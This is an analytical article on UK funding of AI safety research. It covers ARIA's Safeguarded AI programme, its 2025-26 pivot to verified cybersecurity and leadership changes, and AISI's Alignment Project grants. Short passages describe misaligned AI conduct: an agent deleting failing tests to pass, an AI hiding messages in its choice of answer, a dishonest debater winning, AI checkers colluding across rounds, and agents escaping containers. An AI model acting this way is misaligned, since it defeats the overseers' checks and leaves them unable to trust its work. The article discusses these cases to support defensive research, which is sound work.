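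Dalrymple's thesis models this hope as a game between countries or companies that choose whether to confine superhuman AI to guaranteed systems. The revised text of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) assumes that people currently expect the approach to take 30 years of research and to earn 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI. Under those expectations, no player wants to cooperate. If a successful programme changed the expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating would become rational for each player as long as the others did too. Because these numbers are assumptions, the model shows how a demonstration could matter, but not that £59 million would be enough.

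A government can fund this agenda without giving it all of its safety money. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that also includes cheaper methods, such as testing, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. ARIA could concentrate on one agenda partly because other funders were paying for other approaches.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson compares world models with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Dickson argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond such engineering models, because it adds a formal safety specification and the hope of very strong proofs.

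Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who later became programme director, answers this and other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees can be right every time without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows for everything that can happen as well as some things that can't.

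A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that researchers can find overapproximations that are both sound and informative. For a grid, the disagreement is about how wide the model's range of possible demand has to be. A model that allows any demand from zero to the highest ever recorded would almost never be wrong, but the verifier would reject every affordable plan. A narrower range would permit cheaper plans, but demand may fall outside it on an unusual day.

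Ammann's examples only partly answer this. One is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that could play against people after learning entirely in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's errors, so the example is evidence that simple models can work well, but not that anyone can guarantee their accuracy. Another example is a rule for DNA synthesis machines that would reject any viral protein able to help a virus enter human cells, but would also block some useful gene therapies.

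Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system can exist, accurate world models must be possible. This is not very convincing, because the AI's model might be in a form that no person could audit. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them.

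Both sides agree that the approach doesn't suit some fields. Ammann accepts that it won't make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open, and that it works badly where individual choices matter a lot. The critic objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together have a wide reach, and that well-defended infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. Even if the approach succeeded completely, much of the alignment problem would remain unsolved.

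### Who writes the specification?

People don't agree on exactly what words like "harm" cover. If a substitute that is easier to measure is used instead, a capable AI system may satisfy it without doing what people want, as the agent that deletes failing tests does. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty but say that most approaches to AI safety share it.

Ammann's answer is that engineers can list the states a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without writing down everything people value. AI assistants can then look for surprising cases that the draft specification permits. Because the specification is explicit, regulators and the public can argue over it. ARIA planned to spend £4.4 million, about 7% of the programme's budget, on TA1.4, which aimed to work out how they should do so.

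A correct answer could still carry a hidden message if the AI can choose among several correct answers. Ammann therefore wants a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. Many tasks don't have a unique answer. If 1,024 plans for the grid are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests limiting this information when requiring a unique answer is impractical. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit these restrictions, and Ammann's post gives no estimate.

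### Are the proofs too large?

Proving even simple properties of ordinary software has taken specialists a great deal of work. Hatfield-Dodds has argued that the internal numbers of a large AI model are impossible to reason about in this way. Ammann largely agrees, but says that the guarantees would cover the model's output or a much smaller controller, rather than the large model itself, and that AI would do most of the work of finding proofs. When Ammann wrote, in about early 2025, AI systems had gone from solving 26% to 63% of the problems in miniF2F, a test of formal mathematics, within a year.

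AI progress weakens this objection more directly than the other two. A better theorem prover can find longer proofs, but it can't establish whether the world model is true.

Dalrymple also relaxed the standard of proof after the first version of the thesis. The revised version allows methods whose estimates become correct only as computing time grows without limit. These methods are at level 7 on the framework's scale, one level below its minimum for a strong guarantee. The change made the machine learning more feasible but weakened the result.

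Another way to shrink the proofs is to guarantee safety for a short time and then verify again. With the grid figures used earlier, model error adds only about 0.001% to the risk over one hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, however, the total risk comes back to about 10% unless the monitor catches the errors along the way. The guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor looks for signs that it isn't. A monitor is therefore useful even with a real guarantee, contrary to what the critic thinks.

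The same critic called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework paper was less than a year old and several ARIA projects that could serve as tests were under way. ARIA originally scheduled the first products or real pilots for the end of 2027.

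## How Safeguarded AI changed course in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition for a machine learning organisation, the largest planned award in Safeguarded AI, shortly before applications closed. By May 2026 it had also dropped the second phase of applications, shifted the programme's focus to cybersecurity, changed the programme director and published a new thesis. The two cancelled awards made up about 44% of the programme's planned £59 million budget.

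| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | ARIA issues its call for the machine learning organisation | £18m |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA announces that it has stopped the competition and will expand the tools instead | £18m |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of applications | £8.2m or £8.4m |
| By 30 April 2026 | Nora Ammann succeeds David Dalrymple as programme director | – |
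| May 2026 | ARIA publishes the new thesis and opens a cybersecurity call | £20m |
| 4 September 2026 | ARIA starts taking cybersecurity applications on a rolling basis | £2.5m–£3.5m per team |
| By 2 December 2026 | ARIA lists eight cybersecurity projects | £22m |

### Why ARIA stopped the machine learning competition

Paying a non-profit £18 million to train specialised AI systems made sense only if general-purpose models would not soon be able to do the same work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview on ARIA's website, Dalrymple explains why he stopped believing this. Every leading model of the previous 12 months was more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, also exceeded his expectations. He was responding to a trend across four or five models.

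As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably fund none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

Other evidence partly supports the new forecast. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), a call for proposals, cites a test with 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose models wrote code that provably met the specification in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. The rate was 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a proof language. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how developers of Lean used a general-purpose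 model to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

In both cases it was fairly clear from the start what the proof had to establish. The machine learning organisation would also have helped people write specifications and world models for systems such as power grids, and these results provide little evidence about that work. Even so, HASH, a start-up that leads the programme's research on how people work with the tools, reports that people no longer seem to need specialised training to use them.

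### Open access and international agreement

When ARIA dropped the second phase of applications, the pilot projects kept their funding until they were due to end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. In one pilot, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. According to ARIA's programme page, the team is now working with companies to test its results.

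ARIA gave a different reason for this cancellation. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful models to customers, who would receive outputs with quantitative guarantees instead of chatting freely with a general-purpose model. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk "dual-use" AI (AI that can do serious harm as well as good) openly available. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this hypothesis false. If the public can already use such models through an ordinary chat service, it is too late to influence how companies first release them by demonstrating a restricted alternative.

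In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would bring about such agreement. Ammann gives no evidence that it had become less likely, but may well be right.

ARIA therefore gave up what was probably the largest benefit of the original plan. The programme now aims at "societal resilience", which in practice means software and infrastructure that can withstand attacks and failures. Ammann still expects working systems with guarantees to change what engineers and regulators think is achievable, which is a weaker version of the original hope.

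### A toolkit for AI agents

Dalrymple had planned the tools mainly for controlling physical systems, but in the 2025 interview he extended them to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents that people need to audit. The new thesis starts from the observation that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. It cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

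The toolkit would work as a shared database of programs, specifications and proofs. To record a theorem, an agent would have to submit a proof with it, and the database would reject the entry if the proof failed. Many agents could work on their own copies and merge them later. Human reviewers would concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, and a second set of tools would point them to surprising cases.

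According to the thesis, ARIA decided to move the £18 million to these tools, but the published sums are hard to reconcile. The parts of the original plan that ARIA kept, excluding theory, come to £25 million. Adding £18 million for tools and £22 million for cybersecurity gives £65 million, which exceeds the programme's £59 million even without theory. ARIA may have moved some of the £18 million again, spent less than planned elsewhere, or found more money. The programme page still gives the total as £59 million.

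### The cybersecurity projects

Ammann's case for cybersecurity begins with the falling cost of attacks. According to the call for proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. But each repair takes time to reach users and fixes only one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

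DARPA showed in the 2010s that this was possible in principle. Its HACMS programme produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter with a crew, and expert attackers could not break it. The obstacle has been the amount of work required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA wants to find out whether AI can reduce that work enough to make such proofs practical for widely used software.

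One of the call's examples is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers over the internet. In the simplest version, a team would verify the code that reads incoming messages, sets up the encrypted connection and checks the user's identity. The proof would have to cover every sequence of bytes a stranger could send. A more ambitious team would also build a complete replacement for existing SSH servers.

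ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify such components. A single "red team", with £2 million to £3 million, would try to break them. The work runs in eight-week sprints:

- For six weeks each blue team builds and verifies a component, while the red team watches.
- In the seventh week the red team attacks every component and reports what it found.
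- In the eighth week the blue teams study the reports and agree their next targets with ARIA.

The red team looks for attacks that the specification leaves out and for false assumptions about the hardware. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that others can look for the same flaws. The proofs do not cover attacks that trick employees or compromise a supplier, which ARIA treats as a separate problem.

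A typical team would have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Over seven sprints, it could therefore spend £1.4 million of a £3 million grant on computing. Teams can do useful work with much less than the £18 million planned for the machine learning organisation, but they would spend a large part of their funding on AI rather than staff.

By 2 December 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects for £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is unclear whether the red team is one of the eight. ARIA had asked that team to handle three to five blue teams at once, but it may now have up to eight components to attack in a single week.

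The call stayed open for further blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* gives a deadline of 31 October for the next batch, with decisions due on 30 November. On 3 December, ARIA's funding page listed no awards from that batch. ARIA had reserved the right to make none.

ARIA now reviews applications every quarter, although it originally expected to do so about once a month. The call set a minimum project length of ten months, and projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team would have to start by the end of January 2027. Unless ARIA accepts shorter projects or extends the programme, another quarterly round may come too late.

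### A quick correction, or too much reliance on one forecast?

ARIA's decision to stop the competition is good evidence that a focused programme can react quickly. Dalrymple changed his mind five months after issuing the call and needed only a couple of conversations to act on it. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that fixed terms push programme directors to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. It doesn't report how many projects directors have cut, so Safeguarded AI illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

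Stopping early mainly spared applicants and reviewers some work, because ARIA had kept the option of funding nobody and Dalrymple already expected to use it. ARIA had protected the £18 million by dividing the competition into phases, which the organisers of an open call could do too. ARIA took longer to find a new use for money than to cancel the old one. The new thesis appeared about six months after the announcement, and the first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, three months after that.

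ARIA could also have acted sooner. The models that exceeded Dalrymple's expectations had come out over 12 months, so some of the evidence existed before the call opened in June 2025. No scheduled review led to the decision, and it might have come later if the technology officer had not asked that question. The formal review after a year of tool-building was about whether the teams were making progress, and they could have been doing so even as the forecast behind another part of the programme was proving wrong. ARIA could have guarded against this with little effort by writing down the forecast and setting a date to check it.

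The £18 million that depended directly on the forecast about general-purpose models was 31% of the budget, so the opposite criticism, that one forecast had steered most of the budget, is an exaggeration if taken literally. The second phase of applications also depended on how companies would release dangerous AI. ARIA kept the work on theory, tools and social questions, which made up another 45%. When Ammann took over, ARIA told the TA1 teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

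The forecast did have indirect effects. Cancelling the machine learning organisation left the tools without a planned home after 2027, and the new thesis lists their maintenance as an open question.

The change also removed a step that might have failed. Under the invented probabilities used for the original design, the chance of one complete demonstration was 0.34. It rises to 0.56 if general-purpose models are certain to be able to do the machine learning. The cybersecurity teams don't have to wait for the toolkit either, since Ammann invited them to use whatever AI and tools they could get. If each of eight projects had an independent 0.25 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 0.90. However, a success such as a verified login program would be worth less than a proven method for controlling any critical system with superhuman AI.

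The projects all need AI to find proofs about large pieces of software, so they are not really independent. Teams work in short sprints and can change their targets every eight weeks, which limits the damage if progress is slower or faster than expected. This is probably the clearest improvement on the original design. But ARIA kept all the redirected money in formal verification. It revised its forecasts about AI and politics while keeping the same research agenda, and the record doesn't show how it would respond to evidence against the agenda itself.

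The argument for cancelling the competition also applies, to some extent, to the new projects. Dalrymple had originally left out verified software because others already saw its value. If general-purpose models keep improving, other organisations may verify the same software without public money, and AI companies have already begun such work. ARIA's funding would then make a difference more by getting verified software adopted than by producing proofs. ARIA selects teams partly for their plans to get components into use, and it offers to introduce the teams to operators of critical infrastructure, who are often reluctant to replace old systems that can't be switched off.

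### Does verified software count as alignment research?

Most of the cybersecurity work falls outside the usual definition of alignment. A proof that a login program has no security flaws protects a server equally well against a criminal, a foreign government and a misaligned AI, but it does not make any AI system more likely to do what people intend.

In its new thesis, ARIA presents resilience as the goal and alignment as a condition for reaching it. How much AI agents can help with proofs depends on how aligned and reliable they are, so ARIA is watching whether alignment methods keep working as capabilities grow, and whether it can assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If the models do not, a checker would still catch false proofs, but not an agent that had quietly helped to write a misleading specification.

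The change of emphasis also shows elsewhere. On the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Ammann describes her field as AI assurance and civilisational resilience. In June 2026, ARIA's programme page listed Safeguarded AI under the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI". By December, ARIA had moved it to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

Some of the work is closer to alignment. A proof that an AI agent cannot get out of its software container would hold whatever the agent was trying to do, so it contributes to control research. In its call, ARIA also asked for ways to protect the computers that run AI models, including from anyone stealing or altering a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The tools for human reviewers address a central problem in alignment, which is how a few people can check the work of many fast AI systems.

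Dalrymple also wants AI companies to use the open-source toolkit as a source of training tasks, because an agent would gain nothing by deleting failing tests. A proof checker would accept the agent's code only with a proof that the code is correct for every input. He expects this training to make the companies' models better at formal reasoning.

That would help defenders, but it would also make the models more capable in general. ARIA had wanted the machine learning done inside a secure non-profit because it feared misuse. The open toolkit is a different product, which ARIA had always intended to publish, but the same worry applies to any company model that becomes much better at meeting specifications by training on it.

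Dalrymple defends the turn to cybersecurity by arguing that if AI will change society sooner than he expected, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and software teams get feedback faster than teams that work on power grids. This is a reasonable argument about AI risk as a whole, but it does not make the projects alignment research, so anyone adding up public spending on alignment should count the £22 million separately. That is more than the £15 million AISI had when it launched the Alignment Project.

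### Leadership and oversight

Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years and then became its technical adviser. ARIA presents the handover as normal, since its directors usually serve three years with a possible extension of two. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start and knew its teams. By then ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA and, according to ARIA, started in February 2026. The programme's new direction is close to Fisher's earlier work, but in November 2025 Dalrymple had already proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration.

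It is unclear who directs Safeguarded AI now. In June 2026 the programme page listed Ammann as programme director, but on 2 December it listed no one in that post. Agustín Martínez Suñé, the science and technology lead, held the most senior technical role on the page. He previously researched formal verification and machine learning at Oxford. Dalrymple was still the adviser. ARIA's next group of programme directors starts in May 2027, about six months before the cybersecurity projects end. ARIA's programme directors choose the teams and approve changes of target, so even a short vacancy could matter, although the page alone doesn't prove that the post is vacant.

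A dispute also arose over a possible conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair since 2022. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to run its international affairs, and he intended to keep both positions. Officials had known since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter to Parliament from science minister Chris McDonald, McDonald (2026). Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not share information from ARIA with the company.

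Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. ARIA is also a customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Both organisations say Clifford had no part in their commercial discussions, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

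Onwurah had asked the government what assessment it had made beforehand, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal to solve. A second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked similar questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). It also asked the government to publish its assessments and complained that the department had not told it about the resignation.

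McDonald's reply set stricter rules for the remaining two months. ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards, and it could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. He also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. He did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

The episode is evidence that Parliament can act quickly on a visible conflict of interest at the top of the agency, even after the department's own checks had allowed it. It is weak evidence about oversight of research spending, because the committees' questions about ARIA concerned Clifford's position and the rules on conflicts, while ARIA decided internally to stop an £18 million competition. ARIA was designed to work at this distance from ministers and Parliament, so much of the responsibility for noticing a poor decision falls to its own staff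 and board.

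## The UK Alignment Project: an open call across disciplines

In July 2025 AISI asked researchers in any discipline for ideas on keeping advanced AI systems aligned or under control. It received more than 800 applications and announced grants for 60 projects in February 2026. AISI let applicants propose their own methods, whereas ARIA had settled on formal verification before it chose its teams. AISI promised a second round for summer 2026 but has not held one. Several people who ran the first round have left to work on many research agendas within one large organisation.

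### Two earlier calls

AISI had already run two smaller grant schemes. Its first, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, supported research on how AI might disrupt systems such as hospitals, transport and financial markets. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, 20 projects received up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund for work on threats such as the misuse of AI. The UK government put the fund at £5 million.

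The Challenge Fund introduced the application process that the AI Security Institute (AISI) later used for the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants sent a short proposal, and those shortlisted then wrote a full application with help from an AISI researcher, typically over two weeks. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000. The Alignment Project doubled the period of help and raised the usual maximum grant to £1 million.

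AISI asked applicants to its earlier Challenge Fund for research that would not otherwise happen, which is a direct test of additionality. The five criteria it published for the Alignment Project do not include this test.

### How AISI chose the projects

Teams first submitted an expression of interest. According to guidance from the AI Security Institute (AISI), they had up to 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier works. AISI then assessed whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and usable in practice, and whether the team was likely to deliver it.

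| Stage | Planned dates in 2025 | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 30 July to 10 September | More than 800 |
| Shortlist | 17 September | 101 |
| Full application, written with an AISI researcher | To 15 October | 101 |
| Expert review, moderation board and decision | 5 to 19 November | 60 funded |

The numbers come from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Fewer than 13% of applicants reached the shortlist, but 59% of those on it won a grant. AISI therefore rejected most teams on the basis of about 1,200 words each. It had allowed only a week for this stage, or more than 110 applications a day. A short form makes it easy for a mathematician or an economist to try an unfamiliar field, but it gives reviewers little chance to spot a good idea that is badly explained.

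AISI assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping with its plans, budget and argument for why the results would matter. This probably helped newcomers most, since a strong economist may not know which problems alignment researchers have already tried to solve. If sponsors spent only half a day a week on each application, sponsoring the whole shortlist took about 200 days of researchers' time, and 41 of the teams received no funding.

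AISI gave the final assessment to a panel independent of the sponsors, because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal is not a neutral judge of it. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals in depth. A moderation board is the usual way to make different reviewers' scores comparable.

AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they have reported on agreed milestones, although it can pay in advance in exceptional cases. This lets it stop funding a project that has stalled. The guidance has no procedure for moving the money to a project that is going unusually well, so a second round was the natural opportunity to expand the best work.

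### An agenda arranged by discipline

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Its *Our priority research areas* broke these broad questions down into narrower ones for particular disciplines, including complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography. The narrower questions ran roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A game theorist could go straight to the questions about games without first learning how alignment researchers divide up their field.

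This arrangement seems to have attracted wide interest, with applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, although the winning projects were in only eight countries. These figures do not show how many applicants were new to alignment, which would be better evidence of whether the funding led to research that would not otherwise have happened.

The agenda still reflected the views of the Alignment Project staff who wrote it. In their introduction, they said they had deliberately concentrated on areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. Like ARIA's choice of quantitative guarantees, this focus makes grants more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen, but researchers may have neglected these areas because of well-founded doubts.

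Some parts of the agenda were much more detailed than others. Many of its questions concerned scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check alone. AISI staff said the detail reflected what their own teams and collaborators had worked on, and asked readers not to treat it as a ranking. Even so, it is easier to write a convincing proposal when the open problems and earlier work are already set out. AISI also accepted ideas from outside the agenda, and pointed applicants to the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control.

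AISI welcomed people who had never considered alignment, but it also judged each team's expertise and track record. An established professor from another field can meet that standard, but a young researcher with an unusual idea may find it difficult.

The call also overlapped with the agenda of ARIA, one of the project's founding partners. Two of the project's seven advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised it on the AI Security Institute's project website for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Nora Ammann said that ARIA was particularly keen to work on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI, which would complement its own programme. If rigorous guarantees turn out to be impossible for advanced AI, ARIA therefore loses most of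 its investment and AISI part of its own.

### Three of the projects

AISI's announcement described three projects to illustrate the range. In one, LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions, and they can pick up the writers' undesirable habits. Scientist AI tracks where text came from and how far to trust it. For example, if a drinks company claims that its product cures headaches, the system should learn that the company made this claim, but not that the drink works.

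LawZero also divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. ARIA's gatekeeper divides the work similarly but relies on formal proofs, whereas LawZero's components communicate in ordinary language. This lets people follow the exchange and allows it to cover questions that nobody knows how to formalise. To reduce the risk of deception, LawZero trains the checker to behave as little as possible like an agent with its own aims.

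Checks in ordinary language have a known weakness. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument in which the honest debater suspected a mistake but could not find it. Irving thinks any method in which AI systems supervise one another may well face this difficulty once those systems surpass human ability, and he knows of no good solution.

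Bengio also advises the Alignment Project. AISI did not say in its announcement whether the advisers helped choose projects, or how it handled such connections.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues use mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the seller learns its true value to each bidder without trusting anyone. A comparable rule for AI would make honest behaviour the best strategy even for a system with the wrong goals.

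The economists will also study "memory design", because developers can erase an AI system's memory, which no employer can do with staff. Two AI systems that regularly check each other's work might overlook each other's mistakes if they remember earlier rounds and can return the favour later. Erasing their memories after every round would prevent this exchange. Some risk would remain, because two copies of the same model might still behave as if they had an agreement.

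In the third project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing Energy Conserving Descent, the training algorithm mentioned earlier. With today's algorithms, it is hard to predict which of many equally high-scoring models a developer will get. A developer that knew the odds of getting each one could in principle calculate how a change to the training would shift those odds, without training many models to find out. Silverstein and Ganguli will try the algorithm at a meaningful scale and test whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, speeds up training and improves the results.

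These projects rest on different assumptions. LawZero's project depends on checks in ordinary language remaining reliable as AI improves, the economists' project depends on AI systems responding to incentives roughly as economic models predict, and the Stanford project depends on its algorithm working on large models. One of these assumptions could fail without affecting the other two, and in the simple model that independence makes it worthwhile to spread a budget. However, AISI chose these examples to show variety, so the other 57 projects may be more alike.

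### Who paid for it

The money came from an unusually mixed group:

- **Public bodies:** AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation in Britain, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR in Canada, and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.
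- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

AISI puts the total at over £27 million, but the founders of Irving's new organisation, Resolution, call it the "£30m Alignment Project". They may have rounded up or counted later contributions. If the whole £27 million went out as grants, the average was £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 of the 60 projects. The average may be lower, because the total could include computing credits as well as cash.

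The money goes through more than one account. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) reported that a CIFAR programme is paying for two projects by Amii researchers, who were among four Canadians chosen for the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared selection process, in which national funders can support researchers from their own countries. This makes it easier for new partners to join but harder for outsiders to tell who paid for what.

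AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments that universities could not normally afford. Divided equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each. A team in ARIA's cybersecurity programme can spend up to £200,000 on computing in eight weeks. At that rate, £83,000 would last a little over three weeks, although theorists might need no credits, which would leave more for other projects. The partners also offered venture capital for companies with commercial ideas about alignment.

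### Company money and independence

When the project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* suggested that relying heavily on corporate partners raised questions about the project's independence. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked later corporate contributions to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to manage without foreign technology companies.

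The most direct risk is that a company might influence which projects receive money. It could oppose research that might show its own safety methods to be inadequate, for example. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not affect the selection process and only allowed AISI to fund more of the projects that had already passed review. The timing supports this, since AISI had planned to make its decisions by November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026.

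But the rules allowed funders some influence. According to AISI's guidance, each member of the coalition could review and score applications by its own criteria, and final decisions would take these reviews into account. Anthropic and AWS had been members from the start. AISI did not say in its announcement whether any company had scored applications. One of the advisers, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch.

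AISI would depend on the companies even without their grants. It has no legal power to make them share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It therefore has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI or Anthropic, whoever pays for alignment research. If AISI had turned down OpenAI's £5.6 million, it would have funded about 12 fewer average-sized projects and kept most of that dependence.

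OpenAI also has a plausible reason to want research that differs from its own. It argued that AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of theoretical work, and that outside research would be especially valuable if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. Resolution's founders, who are much more critical of the companies, also see a need for variety. They believe most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental.

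This agreement is a good reason to fund research outside the companies, but it doesn't settle whether companies should help choose which research is funded. AISI could easily answer much of the criticism by publishing what each funder paid for and whether that funder had scored applications. Over time, the best evidence will be whether grantees publish results that are unwelcome to their corporate funders.

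### No second round in 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both announced that a second round would open that summer. By August AISI had updated the project website to say, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI does not appear to have opened another alignment call since then. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) itemises the government's October spending plan and lists no new alignment call, although AISI could presumably fund one from the £120 million it was promised.

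Several people behind the project had left in the meantime. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, co-founded Resolution, initially called Sequent, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. More AISI alignment researchers were due to join them. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the founding to June.

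Irving told 80,000 Hours that the move was for family reasons, because being back in the United States was better for Irving's partner. Nothing in this account suggests dissatisfaction with the open call. The order of events also does not show that the departures ended the call, since AISI might have dropped the second round for budget or policy reasons.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still has an alignment team, and in October it was advertising for someone to lead its work on the risks of AI agents. But the selection process depends on experienced researchers to act as sponsors. Irving said in an interview that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, so rebuilding its pool of sponsors may take some time.

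The missing round could have used the results of the first to decide what to fund. In the simple model, a funder gains most from cheap pilots when it can put its remaining money into the ones that succeed. AISI awarded the whole £27 million in the first round, so it needed new money to expand successful projects. ARIA could redirect £18 million within its programme in a few conversations, but AISI would need to hold another competition to make a comparable change. Philanthropists can still expand the best of the 60 projects if the grantees publish their results or AISI shares what it learns from their reports.

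### Resolution's case for one large organisation

The founders of Resolution know of no approach to alignment that is very likely to succeed, so they want to try many and hope that at least one works. That reasoning would also justify an open call, but they want the work done in a single non-profit, with 40 to 80 staff after two years, most of them in Berkeley. In the terms used earlier, they favour low concentration by agenda but high concentration by team.

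They expect different lines of research to solve parts of the same problem. In debate, a scalable oversight method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. A theorist might prove that the systems do best by arguing honestly, but the proof is of little use if training never leads them to that strategy. Researchers who study learning could find out which strategies training actually produces.

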